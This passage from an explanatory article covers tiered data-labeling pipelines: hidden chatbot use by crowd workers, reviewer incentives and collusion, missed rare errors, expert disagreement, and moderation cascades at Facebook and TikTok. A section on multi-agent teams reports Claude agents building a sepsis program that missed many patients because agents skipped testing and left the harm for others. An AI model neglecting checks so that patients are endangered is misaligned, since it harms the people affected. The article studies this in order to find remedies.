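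Most workers who use a model face no penalty. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions. Instructions had clearly prohibited AI for 60 of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, and requesters approved all 60. An operator can avoid punishing people on weak evidence by paying for flagged work and buying another label from someone else. The extra label costs $1, compared with $50 for an expert review. Tracking flags across many jobs would also help identify the few workers responsible for most of the use, with less risk to someone flagged once by mistake.

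### When the model's answer is better

A worker who secretly uses a good model may submit better labels. In the 2023 prevention study by Veselovsky and colleagues, the summaries that the classifier labeled machine-written kept more of the essential keywords than the others did (40% versus 31%), but they were also much more similar to one another. In the pronoun study described earlier, most crowd workers would have improved their labels by copying the best model.

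But a worker whose labels are more accurate can be worse at catching the judge's errors. Suppose there are two possible labels and the judge mislabels 100 of 1,000 items. An independent worker corrects 80 of these errors and wrongly changes 90 correct labels, while a worker who copies a language model's answers corrects 20 and wrongly changes 9. The next table compares using the worker's label as final with sending every disagreement between worker and judge to an expert who makes no mistakes.

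| Worker | Wrong if the worker decides | Items sent to the expert | Wrong if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 110 | 170 | 20 |
| Copies a model | 89 | 29 | 80 |

When a crowd worker has the final say, labels copied from a language model are better than the worker's own. But when the worker's job is to find errors for an expert, copied labels leave four times as many errors in place. Even when copying gives better labels, the operator is paying a worker for an answer it could get directly from a model for much less.

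Copying a model's answers is hardest to justify when the operator wants to know what people prefer. More than half of the assisted submissions in the study by Sehgal and colleagues involved attitudes, evaluations or other personal answers, and a more capable model isn't a better authority on these. Researchers' views on model use also depend on the task. Of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when it was acceptable, 51% described situations where some assistance would be fine, such as polishing grammar or looking up facts, and 12% said it was never acceptable.

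When assistance is part of the task, as in the DeepMind fact-checking study, the operator chooses what workers see and can measure how it changes their answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, compared workers who saw a model's suggested labels with a group who saw none. The operator can't make that comparison when workers use a model without disclosing it. If two of the three votes on the warfarin pair came from the same chatbot, the operator would count them as two people's opinions.

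## How workers respond to being reviewed

Crowd workers who copy a chatbot's answers do it to save effort, and skimming or guessing saves effort too. Whether careful work pays depends on how likely a reviewer is to catch the mistakes that carelessness causes. Let *r* be the share of tasks the operator reviews, *d* the chance that a reviewer notices a wrong label, Δ*e* the added chance of an error from working carelessly, *P* the penalty for an error the reviewer finds, and *c* the value of the effort saved. A worker who cares only about money will work carefully if

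$$
r\,d\,\Delta e\,P\;\ge\;c .
$$

Suppose a worker saves $2 of effort per task by being careless, which raises their error rate from 5% to 35%, and reviewers notice 70% of wrong labels. If the penalty for a caught error is $10, the operator has to review about 95% of tasks to make careful work worthwhile, since 2/(0.7 × 0.3 × 10) is about 0.95. If the penalty is $40, reviewing about 24% is enough. If it is below $9.52, the worker is better off being careless even when the operator reviews every task.

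A large penalty reduces the number of reviews needed, but it also means careful workers lose more money when reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers also reject 10% of correct labels, the operator has to replace *d* in the formula with the difference between the two rates, 0.6. With the $40 penalty, the operator then has to review about 28% of tasks, and a careful worker loses an average of $1.44 per task, mostly for labels that were right. The operator would probably have to raise pay by about that much to keep careful workers.

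Many people work carefully without any threat of a penalty, so the model describes the pressure on workers better than it predicts their behavior. It also assumes that every label is equally likely to be reviewed. If an operator sends only split votes to an expert, a worker who gives the label others are likely to give will almost never be reviewed.

### Choices that a tiered system adds

In a tiered pipeline, a worker can also pass an item up, and the pay for doing so can distort that choice. Suppose a worker earns $5 for each item they settle, the operator reviews 25% of labels, and the penalty is $40. A wrong label then costs the worker an average of 0.25 × 0.7 × $40, or $7. A careful worker who gets 5% of labels wrong nets $2.65 per item, after subtracting $2 for effort and $0.35 in expected penalties.

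If pay per item is flat, so that an escalated item also pays $5, workers earn the most by escalating everything unread. If escalation pays nothing or counts against their record, workers guess on items that an expert should see, because a pure guess between two possible labels still earns $1.50 on average.

A price in between may not solve the problem. Escalation has to pay $3.60 for workers to escalate an item they have read whenever they are less than 80% sure of its label. But careful labeling pays only $2.65, so escalating everything unread again pays best. The operator therefore also has to check whether workers are escalating items that aren't doubtful, for example by mixing in easy items with known labels.

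Reviewers who earn a fixed amount per item or have an hourly quota can work fastest by approving everything, if nobody checks their approvals. This also weakens the incentive for the people they review to work carefully. With a $40 penalty, if *d*, the chance that a review catches bad work, falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the share of tasks the operator has to review to maintain that incentive rises from 24% to 83%.

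Paying reviewers for each error they find encourages them to reject correct labels, because they can earn more by doing so. Scoring workers on agreement with the reviewer encourages them to guess what the reviewer will say. If a reviewer tends to like long answers, workers learn to prefer them too, such as a long, friendly answer about warfarin, and the high agreement rate looks like good quality.

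Collusion becomes profitable when worker and reviewer both gain from an approval, for instance through a team bonus for the number of items that pass. The worker can then label quickly and the reviewer can approve without reading. Assigning reviewers at random and hiding workers' names make collusion harder to maintain, but ending the shared bonus removes the incentive for it.

### Shorter time limits and fewer skips

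People who rate Google's AI products have described some of these pressures. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, for a Guardian article in September 2025. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom the article quotes, reprinted it on casilli.fr in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

One rater said that her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 about six months after she started. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more, and she began to doubt the quality of her work. Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, according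 to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many data points that help measure how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its algorithms or models. The statement didn't address the time limits, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

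Ten interviews can't show how much accuracy fell, and nobody published error rates from before and after the change. But a rater who needs 25 minutes to check every fact can't do it in 15, whatever the penalty for a mistake. A reviewer with the same limit will also miss more of the resulting errors.

Google also restricted raters' ability to skip questions they couldn't judge. Android Authority reported that Google's instructions had told raters to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Google told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't. The note helps only if someone with the right expertise then reviews the item. One rater said he had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject.

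### When a later check weakens an earlier one

A worker who knows that someone else will check a label may take less care with it. The political scientist Scott Sagan discussed this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned that adding guards at nuclear facilities could make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, describes Sagan's three mechanisms:

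- In a *common-mode error*, one fault defeats all the safeguards together. In labeling, an ambiguous instruction might mislead both the worker and the reviewer.
- In *social shirking*, people do less because they expect others to do the job.
- In *overcompensation*, people take more risks because the system seems safer. An operator might cut the crowd's time limit because experts will check the results.

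Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported the first two mechanisms, but in it overcompensation did harm only when a common-mode error also occurred. The simulation depends on assumptions about how guards behave, so it can't show how common these effects are.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the spacecraft's reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but one crash is not enough evidence that fewer would have done better.

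Shirking has to be severe before two checkers do worse than one. If a checker working alone misses 20% of errors, two equally careful checkers working independently miss 4%. If each relaxes and misses 30%, together they still miss only 9%. They do worse than the single checker only if each misses more than about 45%.

Experiments on double-checking suggest that a second check is usually worthwhile. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 imitation mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. When the second inspector couldn't see the first inspector's marks, neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, while solo inspectors found 40%. Two independent solo inspectors would have found about 64% between them.

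In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were correct for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped, so the last nine targets were unmarked.

| Inspector | Seconds per image | Unmarked targets found (of 9) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First of two | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
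| Second of two | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than solo inspectors. With about 19 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in effort. First inspectors may have worked harder because a partner would see their marks, but the extra time they spent compared with solo inspectors fell just short of statistical significance.

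Cymek also describes earlier experiments with clearer signs of shirking. In a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors with other tasks checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results. In a document-checking test, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable first reader, but not when they followed a less reliable one. The risk therefore seems greatest when a busy reviewer checks workers who are usually right.

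### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that it should catch at least 95% of cases and stay within a cost limit. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between them.

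With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. With Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. This is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it.

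Differences in these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender. The researchers observed the behaviors but did not control them, so their tests of possible remedies are better evidence about what to change.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and give every coder a written safety specification. All the agents were Claude models and none was labeling data, but the result suggests that an operator with several AI reviewers should make one of them responsible for the finished labels before adding another round of review.

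### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Even conscientious reviewers miss more errors when there are few to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms radiologists saw during that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the later session. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists did worse in the one where they believed their decisions affected real patients.

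The effect can be larger when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People distinguished targets from other things about as well when targets were rare, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift was larger when they learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high. In some sorting tasks without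 feedback, people instead apply a category more broadly as true examples become rare. A moderator who sees few harmful posts in a week might therefore start flagging milder ones.

Rare errors are a particular problem for checks of kept items. The earlier calculation, that 299 checks give a 95% chance of noticing a 1% error rate, assumed that experts recognize every wrong label they see. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists did, they need 427 checks. Reviewers of escalated items should find it easier to stay alert because errors are more common there. In the invented batch, the judge would have mislabeled 40% of the items it escalated.

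Adding reviewers may not help, because they all become reluctant to report an error. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual annotators missed more than half the targets when 10% of images contained one, and pooling their judgments didn't lower the miss rate. If each of seven independent annotators misses 55% of targets, their majority vote misses 61%.

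People may also become less vigilant soon after an AI system gets something right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign of failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such mistakes when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

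### Hidden test items

An operator can show reviewers errors more often by inserting items with known answers. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection to add fictitious weapons to X-ray images of luggage, then tells the screener afterward that the threat was a test.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method with students looking for the letter T, which appeared in 10% of images. Adding 50 test images to 250 ordinary ones, with feedback on the tests, helped them find more of the targets in the ordinary images without a significant increase in false alarms. In a version with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. Test items with obvious factual errors may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a missing drug warning.

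Other results are mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier project tried seven ways to improve detection. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases led to no more detections than having two people screen each case.

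Hidden tests can also discourage carelessness. If one task in ten is a test and the operator catches every mistake on the tests, the penalty in the opening example has to be at least $67. That may be realistic if failing means losing access to future work. But if workers can recognize half the tests, the necessary penalty doubles. Because an expert label costs $50, operators have a reason to reuse test items, which makes the tests easier to recognize.

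### Paying workers by comparing their labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues used peer prediction to detect low-effort workers. It can also be used to set pay, but the payment rule has to reward more than simple agreement.

Suppose 90% of posts are harmless, and careful workers label 90% of posts correctly, with independent errors. Two careful workers agree on 82% of posts (0.9² + 0.1²). Someone who labels every post harmless without reading it also agrees with a careful worker 82% of the time, because careful workers label 82% of posts harmless. Paying workers for agreeing with a careful worker would give the careful worker and the one who doesn't read the same income.

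The operator can instead pay workers using a simpler version of the earlier score. Each worker gains $20 when two workers' labels match on the same post and loses $20 when their labels match on two different, randomly chosen posts. Two careful workers' labels match 82% of the time on the same post and 70.5% of the time on different ones, so each earns about $2.30 per post on average, enough to cover $2 of effort. A worker who labels everything harmless earns nothing on average. The payment for a single post can range from a $20 gain to a $20 loss, so the operator should average over a large batch before paying anyone.

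Workers can defeat this rule by colluding. If half the posts are long and all workers agree to call long posts harmful and short ones harmless, their labels always match on the same post and match half the time on different ones. Each worker then earns $10 per post without reading any. Workers who all copy the same chatbot can also earn well unless the operator groups the posts by a model's label, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues did.

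The rule can also penalize someone for being right. If most workers prefer the friendly answer about warfarin, a worker who recognizes the danger will match fewer of their labels and earn less. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to rewarding effort on tasks workers understand than to finding the few who know more.

### Blind second labels and later outcomes

Hiding the first label prevents a second worker from copying it and protects disagreements from social pressure. The GlobalLogic raters held meetings to resolve differences, and one told the Guardian that the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers". An operator can record both labels before any discussion and send any disagreement to a third person.

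Having a second worker label an item without seeing the first label costs as much as the first labeling, and may improve results only slightly over showing it. In the last part of the session, Cymek's pairs found about 70% of the targets when second inspectors worked blind, and 67% in the experiment where second inspectors had seen their partner's marks up to that point. Blind review is probably most valuable where the first worker is usually right, because reviewers are most tempted to trust the existing label there.

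An operator can discourage reviewers from approving or rejecting too much by scoring them against later outcomes, such as an expert's verdict or a successful appeal. The score has to count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Higher rewards for catching rare errors may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets compared with equal ones, though a target's frequency still affected detection more than its reward did.

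Appeals, like user complaints, reveal few wrong approvals, so the operator also needs experts to check randomly chosen decisions. With 20 checks, a reviewer who gets 10% of decisions wrong has a 12% chance of a perfect record, while one who gets 5% wrong has a 64% chance of at least one error. Even with 100 checks, which would cost $5,000 per reviewer, the operator would sometimes rank the two in the wrong order.

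## What happens when the experts disagree

When the crowd workers disagreed about the warfarin pair, a physician settled it. If three physicians had disagreed, the pipeline would have had no higher tier to send the pair to. What the label means therefore depends on how the top tier settles disputes. The label could be the answer most physicians chose alone, the one a senior colleague preferred, or the one the group accepted after arguing about it, and these can differ. A mistake at this level stays in the dataset unless someone outside the pipeline challenges it, as critics have done with some answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions.

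### Why experts disagree

Suppose three physicians compare two answers about painkillers, and two choose answer A while the third chooses B. The third may have overlooked a word, and will change the label once a colleague points it out. Or the question may have omitted the patient's age and the third physician assumed someone young and healthy, in which case the group needs more information. If the instructions don't say whether safety matters more than completeness, the physicians may be judging by different criteria, and someone has to clarify the guidelines. Finally, all three may have the same facts and read the instructions the same way, yet differ on how strongly a chatbot should warn about a small risk. More discussion may not resolve that difference of judgment.

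The vote is two to one whatever the cause of the disagreement, so the operator can't identify the cause from the labels. The operator can ask each expert for a short reason and for the passage that decided their label.

*CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), a method for scoring crowdsourced labels, traces disagreement to the item, the worker or the set of available labels. It weights a worker's quality score by the quality of the items and labels, so disagreeing about an unclear sentence lowers the worker's score less. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) scores each item separately for ambiguity and for disagreement, then collects more context for the ambiguous items and sends the disputed ones to a discussion.

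### Majority votes and tie-breakers

In a majority vote, the experts label an item separately and the operator records the most common label. Suppose there are two possible labels, and three experts are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right with probability

$$
0.85^3+3\times0.85^2\times0.15\approx 0.939 .
$$

Experts with the same training may share a mistaken belief, which reduces this gain. A dominant member can also reduce it if the experts talk before they vote. The table compares three cases in which each expert is still right 85% of the time. Its last column assumes that someone settles every split vote correctly.

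| Experts | Majority right | Votes that split | Right if every split is settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 93.9% | 38% | 99.7% |
| All three make the same mistake on 10% of items | 89.2% | 14% | 90.0% |
| One expert always copies the dominant member | 85.0% | 26% | 97.8% |

If one expert dominates the group, its vote is no better than that expert's own opinion. Mistakes that all the experts make are harder to correct, because they agree and see nothing to discuss.

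The items that reach the top tier are unusually hard. *Cicero* (2019), a system for discussions among crowd workers, addresses the problem that voting often fails on the hardest questions, where most voters are confused. If three experts each have a 40% chance of being right, their majority vote is right 35% of the time.

An operator can save money by asking two experts first and a third only when they differ. At 85% accuracy, two experts differ on about a quarter of items, so the average item costs about $113 instead of the $150 for asking all three. If the third expert is no better than the others, the labels are as accurate as those from a three-way majority vote. A senior tie-breaker who gets 95% of disputed items right would raise overall accuracy to 96.5%. But if the disputes are hard enough that the senior expert gets only 70% right, overall accuracy is 90.1%.

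Medical studies often use a senior tie-breaker. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three eye doctors graded each retinal photograph, and one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience settled any disagreement.

In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), three trained experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and a majority normally decided the label. If all three chose differently, or their disagreement pointed to a substantive ambiguity, another expert reread both reports, the scoring criteria and the three experts' reasons. This adjudicator either picked the option that the criteria better supported or documented which criteria settled the dispute, so that the label followed the written guidelines.

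It takes less work to accept any label that a person and a model agree on. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* did this for photographs that specialists hadn't adjudicated. If the person and the algorithm made the same mistake on one of these photographs, the comparison would have counted both as right.

### Discussing until everyone agrees

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much discussion changes the labels. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed.

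The discussions changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 of 1,813 usable photographs, or 6%, and 97 of those changes were to a more severe grade. The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 photographs whose final grade was moderate disease or worse. A doctor or model that correctly identified one of those 25 would have been marked wrong if scored against that vote.

| Grader | Moderate or worse cases found |
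|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 74–82% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88% |
| Each of three other ophthalmologists alone | 75–76% |
| Majority of those ophthalmologists | 84% |

False alarms were much rarer. Every grader correctly cleared at least 97% of the photographs without moderate disease.

The new model's improvement over an older one also looked larger when the researchers scored both against the consensus instead of the majority vote. They used AUROC, the ranking measure described earlier, to score how well each model separated photographs with the disease from those without it. For moderate or worse disease, the older model scored 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus, while the new model scored 0.986 against both.

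For mild or worse disease, sharper images improved the score by only about 1% when the model was graded against the majority vote. When it was graded against the consensus, they raised AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984. This is probably because the earliest signs of the disease are tiny bulges in blood vessels, which doctors often overlook but a model can detect in sharper images. A specialist reviewed 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus, and attributed 69 to missed bulges and 39 to dust spots and other image faults.

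The consensus can still be wrong. The specialists didn't discuss photographs they had all graded alike, so any misses they shared stayed in the answer key. Krause and colleagues also scored the specialists against labels they had helped produce, which probably raised their scores somewhat.

### Which disputes discussion can settle

A group can agree on a label even when the item doesn't have a clear one. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists sort 1,920 half-minute recordings into five stages of sleep. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the recordings and met to discuss 30 of those. They had no time limit and could declare a case irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30.

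These decisions often differed from the majority vote (kappa 0.54). One technologist's original labels matched the decisions no better than chance (kappa 0.02), while the other two had kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. That technologist may have made more mistakes or may have deferred to the others more easily, and the final labels can't show which.

Some disputes arose because the technologists had displayed the signals at different scales, which is easy to correct, and others because a recording contained more than one stage. The researchers suspect that part of the difficulty comes from forcing a gradual transition into a single category, and anyone who later uses the data can't see that difficulty from a unanimous label.

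*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) examines which disputes people can resolve. In one task, crowd workers identified sarcasm in product reviews. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers first labeled each text alone, then discussed disputed texts by chat under pseudonyms. After two rounds, each worker privately chose a final label or "irresolvable".

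Groups were less likely to agree when their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence in the text. In the study's statistical model, if everyone in a group blamed personal taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of those in a group where nobody did. For vague definitions or contradictory evidence, they were about a quarter. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so people who had failed to agree may have been more inclined to call a case subjective.

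Groups were also less likely to agree when members wrote similar amounts than when one wrote much more than another, so a high rate of consensus may partly reflect one person's persistence. The pay may have encouraged agreement too, since workers could earn a 50-cent bonus for a case only if the whole group gave the same answer.

Discussion can make labels more accurate. *Cicero* raised the average crowd worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points through live discussion on a task about people and places, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that showed workers general arguments. Experts may have less to learn from one another than these crowd workers did.

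Experts can also exchange arguments without meeting. In the *Delphi method*, each expert privately gives an answer and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts may then revise their own. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until everyone agrees. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior physician to win by rank, but the facilitator decides which arguments the others see and might leave out an important one. Schaekermann and colleagues therefore kept the anonymity and the rounds in their workflow but showed participants every argument.

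### Locked answers and senior panels

Two benchmarks from 2026 illustrate how developers now combine these methods. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DataSpace*, published in August, tested AI agents on 410 questions whose answers were scattered across databases, documents and videos. At least two reviewers from a pool of 11 experts checked each question:

1. Each reviewer answered the question alone, cited the evidence and submitted the answer, which the system then locked. Reviewers couldn't see the reference answer or each other's work.
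2. The system revealed the reference answer. Each reviewer judged whether it was right and separately wrote the rules for scoring answers, such as how many decimal places to compare.
3. If the reviewers differed on anything, including a scoring rule, they discussed it and had to point to evidence in the files. A majority couldn't overrule a minority.
4. Someone with a separate role repaired the question, the files, the reference answer or the scoring rules, changing as little as possible. The same reviewers then checked the new version independently.
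5. The cycle repeated until they agreed. The team removed any question they couldn't settle.

Locking the answers prevents reviewers from adopting the reference answer or a colleague's view before forming their own. This protection is weaker after a repair, because the same reviewers already know what the dispute was about. A new reviewer would cost more but might notice a mistake that the original reviewers had convinced themselves was correct.

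*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) describes a benchmark whose review process relied more on seniority. Automated filters reduced 6,627 tasks for AI agents to 307, which 14 experienced reviewers then examined. Each task needed one senior review or two junior ones. A panel of three senior reviewers chose 100 of the more than 110 tasks that passed, and at least two senior reviewers examined each of the 100 again. They repaired faulty tasks and dropped those that remained broken or became too easy, which left 82.

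Some of the faults were in the tasks' automatic tests, which rejected correct solutions over details that were not in the instructions. A vote on whether such a solution should pass would not have fixed the test.

The number of human reviewers varied by task, so Shi and colleagues report the minimum number of reviews instead of an overall agreement rate. They do report that two AI auditors reached the same verdict on 66 of 74 tasks. A comparable figure for the human reviewers would help readers judge how much the selection depended on who reviewed a task.

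Dropping disputed items isn't always possible. A benchmark can leave out a question that experts disagree on, but Meta has to either leave a disputed post up or take it down, even if it refers the case to its Oversight Board. Dropping too many items also leaves a test with only clear cases, on which models will probably do better than in practice.

Agreement among physicians can vary widely with the items and the question. Physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of answer pairs in the study by Lyu and colleagues, but on 11 of 12 labels in the small HealthBench sample described earlier. That sample contained only errors that JEV had made with high confidence, so 11 of 12 isn't an estimate of agreement across HealthBench. But the result suggests that a judge can be confidently wrong on items that physicians find clear.

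### One label or a record of the disagreement

Some researchers argue that a dataset should preserve disagreement instead of reducing it to one label. Schaekermann and colleagues cite the argument that dissenters often base their views on information that a group loses when it pushes for consensus. In the sleep study, users would have learned more about a recording from a note that experts had split between two stages than they did from the final label.

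Those who prefer a single label need a clear target for training and testing models. The eye study supports them, since carefully settled labels revealed improvements that the majority vote had partly hidden. A single label also makes someone responsible for a decision that others can challenge.

The two approaches can lead to different reward models. If the dataset records only that A won, a larger gap between the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B) always fits that pair better under the usual formula. If it records that two thirds of physicians chose A, the best-fitting gap is

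$$
r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{2/3}{1/3}=\ln 2\approx0.69 .
$$

The reward model then learns that A is somewhat better, which is closer to what the physicians expressed.

Three opinions are too few to measure how divided experts are. If two of three physicians choose A, the share of all similar physicians who would choose A could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%, at 95% confidence. Narrowing that range for each item would require many more reviews at $50 each.

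Recording every vote can also preserve mistakes. If one of three physicians overlooks the word "warfarin" and votes that ibuprofen is safe, the two-to-one split doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that it is. The critics' case is much stronger when experts have corrected their mistakes, read the same information and still disagree about, say, how cautious a chatbot should be.

When experts disagree, an operator can keep each expert's original label and reasons along with the final decision, at little extra cost. A developer who needs a single label can use the final decision, and others can study the disagreement. If the operator keeps only the final decision, nobody can recover the experts' labels and reasons.

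### Turning a ruling into a guideline

Settling items one at a time takes extra work if the same dispute keeps returning. The discussions in *Judgment Sieve* therefore end with participants proposing a guideline for similar cases as well as a verdict on the item. Similarly, many of the retina specialists' original disagreements disappeared once they had agreed on more precise boundaries between the grades.

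After settling the warfarin pair, physicians might write this rule: "An answer that calls a dangerous drug combination safe ranks below one that warns about it, even if the first answer is friendlier or more detailed." The operator can add the rule to the crowd workers' instructions and the judge's prompt, with the warfarin pair as an example. A second example should show a case the rule doesn't cover, such as a pair in which both answers give the warning and differ only in tone.

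The operator then has to deal with labels it collected before the rule existed. Krause and colleagues had this problem with a related eye condition, which they identified by fatty deposits near the center of the retina. Some specialists had been counting deposits at up to twice the distance the study's protocol allowed. The group settled on the shorter distance and reassessed every test photograph that might be affected. But the photographs used to tune the model had labels based on the longer distance, so the same deposit could count as disease in one set and not in the other.

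Relabeling is much cheaper when the lower tiers can do most of it. In the earlier example, 4,250 of the items the judge kept were about drug interactions. Rerunning the judge on them with the new rule would cost about $43, compared with $212,500 for expert review. Experts could then check 100 of the changed labels and 100 of the unchanged ones for $10,000.

The operator also has to correct the calibration set and choose a new threshold, because the old threshold was chosen for the old prompt. Storing the guideline version with each label lets the operator find outdated labels later. If a developer has already trained a model on the old labels, correcting the dataset won't change the model until the developer retrains it.

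No rule will settle every dispute. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes earlier research on text and image labels in which neither better guidelines nor closer checks on workers could fully resolve the ambiguous cases. A mistaken rule can also do more harm than a mistaken verdict on one item, because the lower tiers repeat the error wherever they apply the rule. Before adopting a rule, the operator can have two experts who took no part in the ruling apply it separately to 50 old cases, at a cost of $5,000. If they disagree as often as the original experts did, the rule needs rewriting.

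## Tiered escalation in social media moderation

Social media companies ran tiered review on a huge scale years before language models could label content. By the mid-2010s, Facebook had three tiers of human moderators, who mostly looked at posts that users had reported. Contract workers in countries such as the Philippines, India and Ireland made up the first tier and did most of the reviewing. Supervisors and specialist moderators made up the second, and lawyers and policy staff at the company's American offices made up the third.

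A contract worker could remove a post, leave it up or escalate it to a supervisor. Workers could escalate a post when they were in doubt, but they always had to escalate certain subjects. A leaked rulebook that one contractor used for Facebook listed these subjects, including credible threats, self-harm, Holocaust denial and maps of Kurdistan. Under one test, a threat was credible if it gave three of four details: time, place, method and target. This test covered a threat to stab a named person at a party but not a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve.

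Reports about suicide or terrorism went straight to the second tier. Facebook often gave the same post to several contract workers, and a supervisor reviewed it if they disagreed. Supervisors also checked random samples of the contract workers' decisions. Facebook was already using two of the remedies for confident errors described earlier, subject rules and random checks. But a harmful post that nobody had flagged reached none of the three tiers.

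Facebook also learned how concrete a rule has to be before a lower tier can apply it. Around 2010, it gave new moderators in India a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, then told them to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, some were removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

### The automated tiers

Software now makes most of the first decisions. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), classifiers decide which posts to leave up, take down or send for human review. This arrangement combines a filter cascade with a confidence cascade. The software leaves up posts that look harmless, removes those it classifies as harmful with high confidence, and sends the rest to people. It can therefore make confident errors both by leaving up harmful posts and by removing harmless ones.

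*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-tier filter at TikTok. The first tier, a lightweight *router*, compares each new video with a bank of known risky videos and sends only those that resemble one to the second tier. This excludes 97.5% of videos from further review. Annotators pick some of the examples in the bank by hand, and a clustering algorithm picks others. TikTok can respond to a new kind of violation by adding examples.

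The second tier is a language model that can also process video. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether a video breaks a rule, and the system converts the model's raw scores for the two words, ℓ_yes and ℓ_no, into a probability:

$$
p_{\text{yes}}=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}} .
$$

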